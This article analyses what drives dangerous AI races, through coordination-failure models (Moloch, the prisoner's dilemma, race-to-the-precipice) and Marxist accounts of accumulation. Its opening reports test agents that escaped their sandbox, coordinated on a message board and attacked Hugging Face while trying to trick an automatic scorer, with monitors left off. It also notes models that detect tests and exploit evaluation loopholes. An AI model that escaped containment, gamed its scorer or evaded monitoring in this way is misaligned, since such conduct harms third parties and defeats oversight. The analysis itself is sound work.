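# Moloch, Coordination Failure and Capitalism as Explanations of Dangerous AI Races

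## The AI race and the question of what drives it

An AI race is a competition in which developers or states speed up their work on artificial intelligence, and accept more risk in doing so, because they fear being overtaken. A laboratory is racing in this sense if it skips a safety test because a rival is about to release a model, but not if it moves fast because its engineers are good. Many people in the field think such a race is under way and is dangerous, but they disagree about what drives it. Some blame a failure to coordinate, others blame capitalism, and others blame the convictions and rivalries of the people in charge.

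The question became urgent in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test, with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages on a message board they had made, and that some 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI did not learn of the breach until about a week after it happened.

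OpenAI had missed warnings. One of its teams saw an agent using the message board in late May, and a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call let the evaluation continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag trouble, but it had not switched them on for these tests. It estimates that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

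None of this proves that competition caused the lapse. OpenAI blamed training that had rewarded cheating, tasks that gave the agents no safe way to give up, and gaps in its own monitoring. It did not blame its rivals, and a company without rivals could have made the same mistakes. Still, the attack intensified the debate inside the companies. More than 1,000 employees of frontier developers (the organisations that train the most capable models of their time) signed an open letter in favour of pacing AI. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic, accusing both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Kim, in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*, presents Coxon's story as an example of an industry in which nobody wants to slow down first.

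### Who is racing, and what makes it dangerous

The best-known competitors in late 2026 are the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Chinese developers such as Z.ai compete with them, partly by publishing models that anyone may download. The US and Chinese governments back their countries' companies but behave differently. In 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote both in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, and judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond human ability.

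Three researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, describe "multiple, overlapping races" among states, firms and researchers, each with its own incentives (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*). For anyone who wants to slow AI development, the most important distinction is between races among companies and races among countries. The journalist Shakeel Hashim, quoted in Scott Alexander's blog post *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* (Astral Codex Ten), points out that the US government could settle the contest among American companies by regulating them all. The contest with China needs a treaty and a way for each side to check that the other is keeping it.

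The most mundane danger of an AI race is that it leaves less time for testing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how one company announces a breakthrough and the others rush out their own releases, cutting short their planned safety evaluations. Testing is also getting harder. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers may miss a dangerous ability before release. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most such risk management was still voluntary.

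Competition can also weaken safeguards, because a safeguard starts to look like a handicap when a rival does without it. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with American models, their guardrails blocked the work because the providers could not tell a defender's request from an attacker's. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) recounts that the company turned instead to GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model from Z.ai. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's lead on AI, concluded in a post on X, "We're only making ourselves less competitive" (Fortune, 2026). The guardrails did hamper a defender in this case, but the same reasoning would count against almost any precaution that burdens a company and that a competitor skips. The law does not require much either. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, noted that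 none of the current policies on frontier models would have obliged either company to disclose the attack, even to the government (Fortune, 2026).

The gravest danger is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop the systems they have built. Rendall and his co-authors count it as the only new risk of an AI race, since earlier arms races also carried the risks of falling behind a rival or setting off a war. The Hugging Face attack was a small instance of loss of control. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated it at OpenAI's request, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The attack was far from a permanent loss of control, but for several days nobody at OpenAI knew what its agents were doing, and the company itself used the words "warning shot".

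### Why two careful labs might both go fast

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, has a standard model for this predicament. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at RAND in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* recounts, later supplied the story of two prisoners to explain it to psychologists. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, apply it to AI. With their numbers, and with two labs in place of their two unnamed agents, it looks like this (a higher number is better for the lab that gets it):

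| | Lab B is careful | Lab B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Lab A goes fast** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If Lab B is careful, Lab A gets 3 by being careful too and 4 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 2 by going fast. A does better by going fast in either case, and so does B, so both end up with 2 although both could have had 3. This is a coordination failure, an outcome that all parties like less than another they could reach by acting together. Only the order of the numbers matters, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who set up the table in order to attack it, think that people who favour racing have the order wrong.

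Abraham and colleagues model two countries that each choose a baseline or an accelerated path to AGI. Arriving first is worth A and arriving second is worth B. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk of catastrophe. A country on the baseline path has a chance x, below one half, of arriving before an accelerating rival. Accelerating against a baseline rival therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is the increase in the chance of arriving first multiplied by the value of arriving first rather than second. If that gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

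If c is large enough, a country does better to stay careful when its rival is careful. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is one quarter, so that the gain from accelerating is 2. Two careful countries can each expect 6. If one of them accelerates, it expects 7 instead when c is 1, but only 5 when c is 3. With c at 3, mutual care is stable as long as each side believes the other will stay careful. But mutual haste is also stable, because against a fast rival a careful country expects 1 and a fast one expects 3.

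*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, draws the same distinction using the probability that a new superintelligence destroys its makers along with everyone else. If that outcome is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 per cent chance of it is enough to make restraint the best response to restraint. If it is only as bad as winning is good, the chance must be at least 50 per cent. This threshold depends on whose gains and losses are counted. One commenter on the essay observed that a decision-maker who expects superintelligence to save him from dying of old age may value winning very highly.

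In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab goes fast even when it is certain that its rival will be careful. When the risk is great enough, a lab goes fast only because it fears its rival will, and trustworthy proof of restraint could end the race without any punishment. Experimental evidence gives some support to fear as a driver. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development in a game, and found that falling behind drove unsafe choices. However, the participants had far less at stake than the head of a company and did not answer to shareholders.

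### Costs for others, and two meanings of profit

The table leaves out the people who bear externalities, which are costs or benefits of an action that fall on people other than the one who acts. Hugging Face, which had no part in OpenAI's tests, bore such a cost. Suppose an accident would do 100 units of harm, of which the lab would bear 10, and extra testing at a cost of 30 would prevent it for certain. Society should want the testing, but a lab counting only its own losses would skip it, even if it had no competitors. Two labs that trusted each other perfectly could also agree on a pace that suited them both but endangered everyone else. Competition makes matters worse. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) cites a long literature in which externalities and competition together produce a race to the bottom. Labs do bear some of the damage, however. An expert in a survey of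 272 specialists, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), remarked that developers will want to avoid an AI version of Three Mile Island, the American nuclear accident of 1979, because of the backlash that would follow.

Critics of capitalism use "profit" in two senses. The profit motive is the desire of owners or managers to earn a return. It varies in strength, and a founder can decide to put it second. Capital accumulation is the reinvestment of profit to make more profit, and competition forces it on firms whatever their owners want. If a manufacturer is content with a modest income but a competitor spends its profits on better machines and cuts its prices, the manufacturer must invest as well or lose the business.

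Something similar may hold for AI laboratories. Alexander argues in his post on the Hugging Face debate that a lab that stopped on its own would lose its researchers and funding, and its cloud providers would sell the computing power to someone else. He gives this as a reason coordination is necessary, but a Marxist could accept the same account as a description of accumulation. Better owners might solve the problem if labs race because their current owners want to, but not if competition forces them to, since any owner would face the same pressure.

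### Three accounts and a test

According to the coordination account, each developer would slow down if the others did, but would lose too much by slowing down alone. Its best-known image is Moloch, a name Alexander took from an Allen Ginsberg poem for the force that pushes competitors to sacrifice what they all value.

According to the explanation that blames capitalism, companies race because investors expect returns and because any firm that stops reinvesting loses ground to its competitors. The danger to the public persists because the owners collect the gains while most of the harm falls on other people.

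The explanation from belief and rivalry attributes the race to particular people who think that AGI is near, that whoever builds it first will hold decisive power, and that a certain rival must not get there first. On this view, without those beliefs, the same companies in the same market might compete no more intensely than makers of office software do.

Each account names a cause, so one way to test it is to ask whether the race would continue without that cause if everything else stayed the same. For the coordination account, the question is whether developers would still race if each had a reliable guarantee that the others would keep to an agreed pace. If they still chose a reckless pace, mistrust would not be the only cause. For the capitalist account, the question is whether the laboratories would still race if they belonged to states or charities that distribute no profit but remained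 rivals. For the account from belief, it is whether the race would continue if everyone concerned believed AGI was many decades away, but the firms, investors and market remained.

The test of removing one cause while holding the others fixed has weaknesses. Two causes may each be strong enough to sustain the race alone, so removing either changes nothing. Two others may work only in combination, as fuel and oxygen do in a fire, so removing either ends the race and each camp can claim that its cause was the decisive one. Holding the other causes fixed is also hard, since removing a lab's investors also removes its money for computers. And removing a cause may slow the race without ending it. Alexander guesses that removing any single company would slow AI progress by less than 10 per cent, which, if he is right, counts against explaining the race by the character of one firm or chief executive.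 Nobody can run these experiments on the whole industry, so the evidence has to come from cases where one cause happened to be absent while the others remained, such as states that raced without private profit or laboratories that began as charities.

### Whether there is one race at all

Some observers think the picture of an AI race is wrong. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* rejects the idea of a contest with a single finish line and a single victor, arguing that neither America nor China can achieve true dominance in the technology. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a narrower definition, under which a country races to AGI only if its main reason for what it does about AI is to get there before others. They argue that a race needs a defined goal, noting that nobody speaks of a race for GDP. In 2025 they doubted that a race had begun by this definition. Abraham and colleagues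 mention signs that the United States concentrates on building frontier models while China concentrates on spreading their use, which would mean that the two countries have different goals. Sherman adds that the countries depend on each other more than the slogans suggest, citing an American company that used a Chinese model to investigate an attack by another American company's agents.

These doubts affect the three accounts differently. If there is no finish line, there is much less reason to expect a large reward for going fast alone, which weakens the argument from the prisoner's dilemma. The capitalist account is almost unaffected, because companies can compete for customers and capital without a finish line. If the race is largely a story that officials and executives tell, the account from belief becomes stronger, because people who believe the story will relax rules and hurry releases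 whether or not anyone is chasing them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn that a country that starts racing makes its rival more likely to race too.

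## The coordination-failure account: Moloch and the race models

The coordination account owes much of its popularity to Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), which turns to AI only near its end. Alexander asks why societies keep up arrangements that everyone in them hates. He illustrates the puzzle with a dialogue from the *Principia Discordia*, a spoof scripture, in which a man complains to a goddess that people everywhere are hurting each other. She asks what is wrong with that if it is what they want to do, and when he protests that nobody wants it, she tells him that they should stop.

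Alexander replies that they cannot, because anyone who stops alone ends up worse off and nobody can make the others stop at the same time. He calls this situation Moloch. The demon is a metaphor, and he thinks that picturing the system as a person makes it easier to notice that nobody is steering it. Many readers take Ginsberg's Moloch to be capitalism. Alexander accepts that capitalism is a big part of what the name covers, but thinks it does not quite fit.

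### How a multipolar trap works

In a multipolar trap, many parties compete for some good. One of them discovers that it can get more of that good by giving up something else they all value, and it pulls ahead by doing so. The others can copy it or lose their place to those who do. Once everyone has copied it, the competitors stand in the same order as before, but they have all lost what they gave up. The process starts again as soon as one of them finds something else to sacrifice.

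In one of Alexander's examples, a family with two incomes can outbid a family with one for a house, so other families take second jobs too, until everybody works more and lives in the same houses as before. Competition could reduce safety testing at AI labs in a similar way. Suppose each lab tests a new model for three months, and one cuts this to two so that it can release first. If the others follow, no lab is ahead and all of them test for a month less.

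His most detailed example is a lake shared by a thousand fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's income by $1 a month, so if all of them pollute, they earn nothing. Each farm can remove its waste with a filter that costs $300 a month, so if all of them use filters, each earns $700. But if k farms have no filter, each of those farms earns 1,000 − k dollars, and each farm with a filter earns 700 − k. An owner who disconnects his filter therefore gains $299, whatever the others do, while the other 999 farms lose $1 each.

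Steve disconnects his filter first and earns $999. By the time 400 farms have no filter, he earns $600, less than when every farm had one, so he asks the other farmers to sign a pact to use filters. Everyone signs except Mike, who now earns $999 while the signatories earn $699, and one by one they start to envy him.

Alexander also imagines a country in which every citizen must give himself electric shocks for eight hours a day. Everyone must unite to kill anybody who refuses, speaks out against the rule or fails to enforce it. He uses the country and the lake to make the same point, but only the lake is a prisoner's dilemma. If all the farmers reconnected their filters on the same day, each could still gain $299 a month by disconnecting, so their pact needs a penalty larger than that. The citizens need only a signal to stop that everyone trusts, because once they had all stopped on the same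 day, nobody would have a reason to start again. An AI race could be either kind of problem, depending on how great the danger is.

### What holds the traps back

If these traps always closed, the world would be far worse than it is. Alexander gives four reasons why it is not:

- **Spare resources.** Competitors who have plenty can afford things that do not help them compete.
- **Physical limits.** Some sacrifices do not pay. An employer who never let his workers sleep would soon get very little work out of them.
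- **Utility maximisation.** Often the way to win is to give people what they want, as when a coffee grower sells more by growing better coffee.
- **Coordination.** Governments, guilds and even friendships can hold all the competitors to a rule at once.

The third protection lasts only while what sells is also good for the buyer. Alexander imagines coffee growers who discover a pesticide that raises yields but sickens customers, who don't know about it. The market then rewards the growers who use it.

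He expects new technology to weaken all four. Machines that never tire remove the physical limits on work. If software can do the work of people and copy itself, it can multiply until it uses up any surplus, and a business may no longer need to please human workers or customers to prosper. Better communication can help people coordinate, but technology can also help holdouts escape the rules or overpower those who enforce them. He therefore puts his hope in what he calls a Gardener, a power strong enough to end the competition and committed to human values, and he thinks a superintelligence could be one. This conclusion is awkward for anyone who wants to slow AI down, because a developer who accepts it has a new reason to hurry.

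### Does the argument need everyone to be selfish?

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a long reply on the blog Nintil, begins by objecting that the essay seems to assume completely selfish behaviour. The blogger contends that if people are only 95 per cent selfish, there is reason to believe that niceness can triumph.

In the fish-farm example, the outcome depends heavily on what the 95 per cent means. Suppose every owner values a dollar of a neighbour's income at five cents of his own. An owner gains $299 by disconnecting his filter and counts the harm to his 999 neighbours as only about $50, so he disconnects it. He would leave it on only if he valued a neighbour's dollar at about 30 cents or more. If instead one owner in twenty cheats and the rest keep their word, 50 farms pollute, the other 950 earn $650 each, and the lake is nearly as productive as before. The pact then collapses only if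 the honest owners start copying the cheats.

Neither version fits AI exactly. A chief executive who cares even slightly about each of eight billion strangers should have a strong reason not to risk killing everyone. But a single reckless developer might cause a disaster for everybody, whereas the lake can absorb fifty cheats. Unselfishness can also speed up a race, because a lab leader who believes that his rival is careless may conclude that he owes it to humanity to win.

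The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, considers the essay's list of protections incomplete. He argues in later posts in the series that competition is seldom fierce enough to force people to sacrifice everything else. Frontier AI looks very different from a lake with a thousand farms, since a handful of companies with rich backers lead the field and their chief executives could meet around one table. But having few competitors does not by itself make a race safe, and a simple model of rival teams shows why.

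### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race to the precipice

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report for the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI first. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

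Success is worth 1 to the winning team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much worse it thinks a rival's safe victory is than its own. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap D. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level below s − D. It has two options:

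- If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e with probability s and nothing otherwise, which comes to s(1 − e).
- If it undercuts the leader, it wins with a safety level just below s − D, which is worth about s − D to it.

The runner-up gains by undercutting the leader if s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as D/e without tempting the runner-up to overtake, and it has no reason to choose a lower one. If D is larger than e, the leader can choose complete safety.

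With a lead of D = 0.3 and enmity of e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of s = 0.3 and the probability of disaster is 70 per cent. With e = 0.5, it chooses s = 0.6 and the probability falls to 40 per cent. With e = 0.3, it takes every precaution and the probability falls to zero. The risk falls in these examples because each team minds less if the other wins, without any change in technical ability or any agreement between them.

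The coordination account stops applying in the model when enmity (e) is strong enough to turn the coordination problem into a plain conflict. With e = 0.5, the leader's expected payoff is 0.6 and the runner-up's is 0.3. If both could commit to complete safety, the leader would still win, and the payoffs would rise to 1 and 0.5. Both would gain, so the race is a coordination failure in the strict sense. With e = 1, the leader would still gain from this pact, but the runner-up gets nothing either way. It has no reason to sign unless the leader shares the prize or they agree before either knows who will be ahead.

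The source of the enmity does not affect the model's results. A company might dread a rival's victory because it would lose its market, or because it thinks the rival's leaders would abuse the power. The model therefore cannot show whether the company is motivated by greed or conviction.

### Why knowing more can be worse

Armstrong and colleagues then asked what happens when teams know less. They assumed each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners. The table gives the probability of disaster from their formulas for µ = 2.

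| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In the model, ignorance is always safest. If two ignorant teams with e = 1 both plan to be completely safe, and one cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by half a point. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds a one-point risk of disaster. The gain and the loss cancel out, so it has no reason to cut. When teams can compare themselves, a close runner-up knows that a small cut could win the race, and the leader has to cut its own safety in response.

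It is less clear whether teams should keep their capabilities private. In the table, private knowledge is slightly safer than public knowledge or about as safe. When enmity is low and skill matters little, public knowledge is safer. With two teams, e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the risk is 78 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 67 per cent if the teams also know each other's.

More teams usually mean more danger, as the lower half of the table shows. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. With e = 0.5 and µ = 4, the risk is 4.0 per cent with five teams and 4.7 per cent with two. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that merging teams will usually help, as will anything that builds trust between them.

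*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies the same question for states developing a dangerous military technology. It finds that states that learn they are far apart can be more cautious, but states that learn they are close have more reason to take risks.

### When danger makes racers stop

The teams in *Racing to the precipice* choose their safety level once and cannot react to each other. Companies can watch their rivals and change course, which leaves more room for cooperation. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield asked what would make AI companies more willing to be careful when it is costly. They argue that companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust the others to do the same, and if they all gain a lot when everyone cooperates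 and lose a lot when nobody does. It also helps if a company loses little by being careful alone and gains little by cheating.

The two labs in the prisoner's dilemma show how these conditions work together. Suppose that liability for unsafe releases cuts the reward for cheating on a careful rival from 4 to 2.5, which is less than the 3 that each lab gets when both are careful. A lab now does better by being careful if it is more than 80 per cent sure that its rival will be careful too. If a careful lab also gets 1 instead of 0 when its rival cheats, this threshold falls to two-thirds.

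Some heads of AI companies have said they would stop on such terms. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Neither risked much by saying so, since neither had reason to expect all his competitors to stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask what makes coordination hard.

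In this model, two firms develop the same technology. Each firm's profits rise as its own technology improves and fall as its rival's does. Whenever the more advanced firm goes further, it risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm can stop at any time but cannot start again. After stopping, it keeps earning from what it has already built. The danger ends once both firms have stopped.

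A firm has to weigh the percentage growth in its profits against the chance of disaster. If another month of development would permanently raise its profits by 3 per cent and carry a 2 per cent chance of disaster, the firm will continue whatever its rival does. If the chance of disaster is 4 per cent, it would rather stop, provided that its rival stops too. The firms therefore have a coordination problem when the risk is high, but are simply competing when it is low.

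In one of their examples, a firm's profits depend on its market share. With the illustrative numbers in one of their charts, if two firms split the market evenly whatever they do, they would stop after running a 22 per cent risk of disaster. If a technical lead wins customers, the total risk is between 44 and 78 per cent. These figures are not estimates of real danger, but they show how much risk competition for customers can add even when both firms eventually stop.

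If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race cannot go on forever. At some level of danger, a firm that stops can count on its rival to stop too, because the rival no longer has anyone to race against. But if each firm learns of a halt only after a delay, the firm that stops loses ground while the danger continues. When the delay is long enough, both firms may never stop, and in the model a disaster is then certain eventually. With a shorter delay they do stop, but each would prefer the other to stop first.

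Trust between firms also matters. In a simpler version of the model, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm suspect that its rival is a fanatic that will never stop. If the suspicion is strong, the firms always race to ruin. If it is weak, two rational firms almost always stop. In between, either outcome is possible. Faster monitoring can at first make things worse in this middle range, because it encourages each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

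Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes races more dangerous, and Fudenberg and Koh found that it usually makes them safer. The results are compatible because they concern different kinds of information. A developer has a reason to cut corners if it learns that a rival is just behind, but a reason to stop if it learns that the rival has stopped. An agreement to slow down should therefore let companies check that the others are keeping to the limits, without telling them more than necessary about how good their rivals' models are.

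Other economists are less hopeful that danger will stop a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a catastrophe that harms every player equally, whoever causes it. The harm appears on both sides of each player's comparison between racing and waiting, so it cancels out. A worse catastrophe does not deter the players, and it widens the range of conditions in which they deploy AI at an expected loss. The paper recommends a liability that falls only on the player who deploys an unsafe system, because that would not cancel out. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, likewise found that when the market is large enough, firms will race even if they expect AGI to leave them worse off.

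The disagreement is about whether one developer's restraint changes what the others do. Stopping removes the danger if a rival will see the halt and stop too, but if the rival will build the dangerous system anyway, stopping gives up the prize without making anyone safer. A chief executive who says that holding back would only hand the lead to someone else is assuming that no rival would follow, which is false in some races.

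### What people do in an experimental race

Game-theoretic models assume that players calculate, but real people may not. For the AI race experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 participants online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately.

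The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The company in front won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies shared the prize. But a winner could lose everything in a setback, which was more likely the more often it had chosen unsafe development. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

On average, participants chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time in the 10 per cent group and 56 per cent of the time in each of the others. This gap was real but modest, about a third of a standard deviation. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, and that a person's appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would influence how often they chose unsafe development. The data supported neither prediction.

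The clearest pattern was that participants were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. The odds were about 2.4 times as high in one analysis and 1.9 times as high in a more detailed one. When a further analysis accounted for some pairs possibly being more reckless than others throughout, the ratio was about 1.3, which could be chance (p = 0.057).

The evidence for the effect in the study's title is weaker. Falling behind had a statistically significant effect in only one of the four main analyses that included a player's position in the race, and only when both players had just played safe. In that case, each step of lead cut the odds of unsafe development by about a quarter. In two of the other analyses, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The researchers also looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed.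 The study is therefore better evidence that people respond to a rival's recklessness by being reckless themselves than that they panic when they fall behind.

The rules of the game also made restraint hard to sustain. In a nine-round race against an opponent who always played safe, one unsafe round was enough to win by half a step. Even in the 90 per cent group, playing one unsafe round carried only a 10 per cent risk of losing everything, and its expected payoff was about 99 points, compared with 59 for a safe tie. A setback also hurt only the winner, whereas a disaster in the race models ruins everyone, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether a shared danger would have made people stop.

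People also behaved differently from one another under the same rules, and those whose first choice was unsafe were somewhat more likely to keep making unsafe choices. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a follow-up in which frontier AI models played the same kind of race, the models' strategies were more extreme and less varied than people's. Some of the variation among people was probably inattention or noise, but they should have behaved much more alike if the structure of the race determined everything. The character of the people running AI companies may therefore matter more than the race models assume.

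## The capitalism account: profit, accumulation and the replacement of labour

The race models assume a prize and describe how rivals compete for it. Critics on the left ask why the prize exists, and why it is large enough for companies to risk a disaster over. Their strongest answer links several causes. Competition forces firms to reinvest their profits. AI could cut labour costs, and might one day free owners from needing workers at all. Investors have more money than they can place profitably elsewhere, so they invest heavily in AI, and the returns they expect determine how fast developers have to move. These claims come from different writers, and some have much better support than others.

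### Why a firm cannot stand still

Marx, in *Capital Volume One* (1867), follows the owner of a spinning mill who reinvests £2,000 of profit and earns another £400 from it. If he reinvests the £400 at the same rate of 20 per cent, it earns £80. A mill that reinvested all its profit at that rate would be about six times as large after ten years, while a mill whose owner spent the profit would not have grown. The larger mill can then undersell the smaller one.

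Marx concluded that competition imposes accumulation on each capitalist through "external coercive laws", because an owner has to keep enlarging his capital to preserve it. Unlike a miser, who piles up money because of his character, a capitalist does so because of his position.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation* (2026), the University of Johannesburg scholar Scott Timcke sees this pressure among AI developers. When better chips or algorithms make training cheaper, competition leads developers to train larger models instead of spending less. He cites estimates that OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about $5 million to train in 2020 and GPT-4 about $100 million in 2023.

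Garrison Lovely's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), a cover story for the socialist magazine Jacobin, shows how competitive pressure can weaken safety. Alarmed by competition from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, Google declared a "code red" and reconsidered how much risk it would accept. It then released its rival, Bard, over the opposition of staff who had called the chatbot "a pathological liar". Lovely also quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who doubts that good intentions matter much under such competition.

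Marx's mill owner goes bankrupt if he falls too far behind his competitors. Google was in no such danger in early 2023. Its search business earned enormous profits, and it could have waited a year to release a chatbot. If anything compelled it to hurry, it was the prospect of losing future growth, which worries shareholders long before it threatens a company's survival.

### A machine that produces labour

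Owners have replaced workers with machines for centuries, but only up to a point, because somebody still had to run the machines. Lovely's book *Obsolete* (2026) is about an attempt to remove this limit. He describes AGI as a machine that "doesn't make products or services, but produces labor itself", and prefers this description to the picture of an artificial mind. He calls the effort to build it the Obsoleting Project. OpenAI similarly defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

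Suppose a bookkeeper costs her employer $300 a day and a model can do the same work with $5 of computing. The first firm to use the model can keep the saving as profit or cut its prices to win customers. Its competitors then have to use the model too or charge higher prices. Their bookkeepers lose their jobs even if every employer wanted to keep them. The developer that sells the model has a potential market as large as the wages it replaces, which would be very large if models could do most of the economy's work.

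Employers would have reasons beyond price to replace workers with AGI. In his newsletter post *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, Lovely notes that a compliant AGI would take no breaks and never join a union. Its owner could run as many copies as the available computers allowed. If the copies could do AI research, they would help to build better ones, and the profit from each generation would pay for the next. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, told Lovely that a maximally efficient market economy would end up without humans, who are "just very inefficient creatures for making money".

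Replacing labour also creates a safety problem. A system that needs constant supervision saves little on wages, so a company earns more from one that it can leave to work alone. The company therefore has a reason to give its models more freedom before anyone knows whether they can be trusted with it.

There is some evidence that customers want to buy what Lovely describes. Timcke reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, reached annualised sales of $1 billion within six months of its launch and passed $2.5 billion by early 2026. *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?*, Jacobin's review of Lovely's book, describes a software engineer whose colleagues now respond to hard problems by asking why he doesn't just give them to Claude. He feels they no longer see him as an authority. He still has his job, though, and customers may end up using these products quite differently from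 how the companies selling them hope.

Marxists see a further problem in automation, though this is the most disputed part of the account. In the theory that Timcke uses, profit comes from surplus value, the value that workers produce beyond the value of their wages. If s is surplus value, c is spending on machines, buildings and materials, and v is spending on wages, the rate of profit is s/(c + v). If a mill spends £8,000 on c and £2,000 on v, and its workers produce £2,000 of surplus value, the rate is 20 per cent. If mechanisation raises c to £18,000 while v and s stay the same, the rate falls to 10 per cent. The first owner to mechanise still gains, because he can sell at his rivals' price while producing more cheaply, but the rate falls once they have all bought the machines.

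AI developers spend far more on computers than on staff, so on this theory their industry should find it unusually hard to make a profit. Timcke admits that he is inferring this, since the leading developers publish no audited accounts, and says his figures are consistent with the theory but do not prove it. Most economists also reject the premise that only labour creates surplus value. The rest of the argument does not depend on this premise, because a firm has a reason to replace workers whenever machines are cheaper, wherever profit ultimately comes from.

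### Surplus capital and the AI boom

Timcke argues that the AI boom is mainly a response to over-accumulation, in which owners have more capital than they can invest at an acceptable profit. He draws on the sociologist Giovanni Arrighi, who described a recurring pattern in the economic leadership of the Dutch, the British and the Americans. Investors in the leading country first put their money into production and trade. When returns from these fall, they turn to finance, which Arrighi saw as a late stage of the country's dominance. In the United States, the financial sector's share of corporate profits rose from 10 per cent in 1980 to 40 per cent in 2006.

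Timcke accepts that AI investment combines physical investment, such as building data centres, with financial speculation, but thinks that the prices investors pay and the losses they tolerate make it look more like speculation. In 2025 investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion, 25 times its annual revenue of $12 billion, while it was losing money. OpenAI also signed a contract to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle. Musk's xAI was reportedly losing $1 billion a month. Companies in this position depend on repeated rounds of funding.

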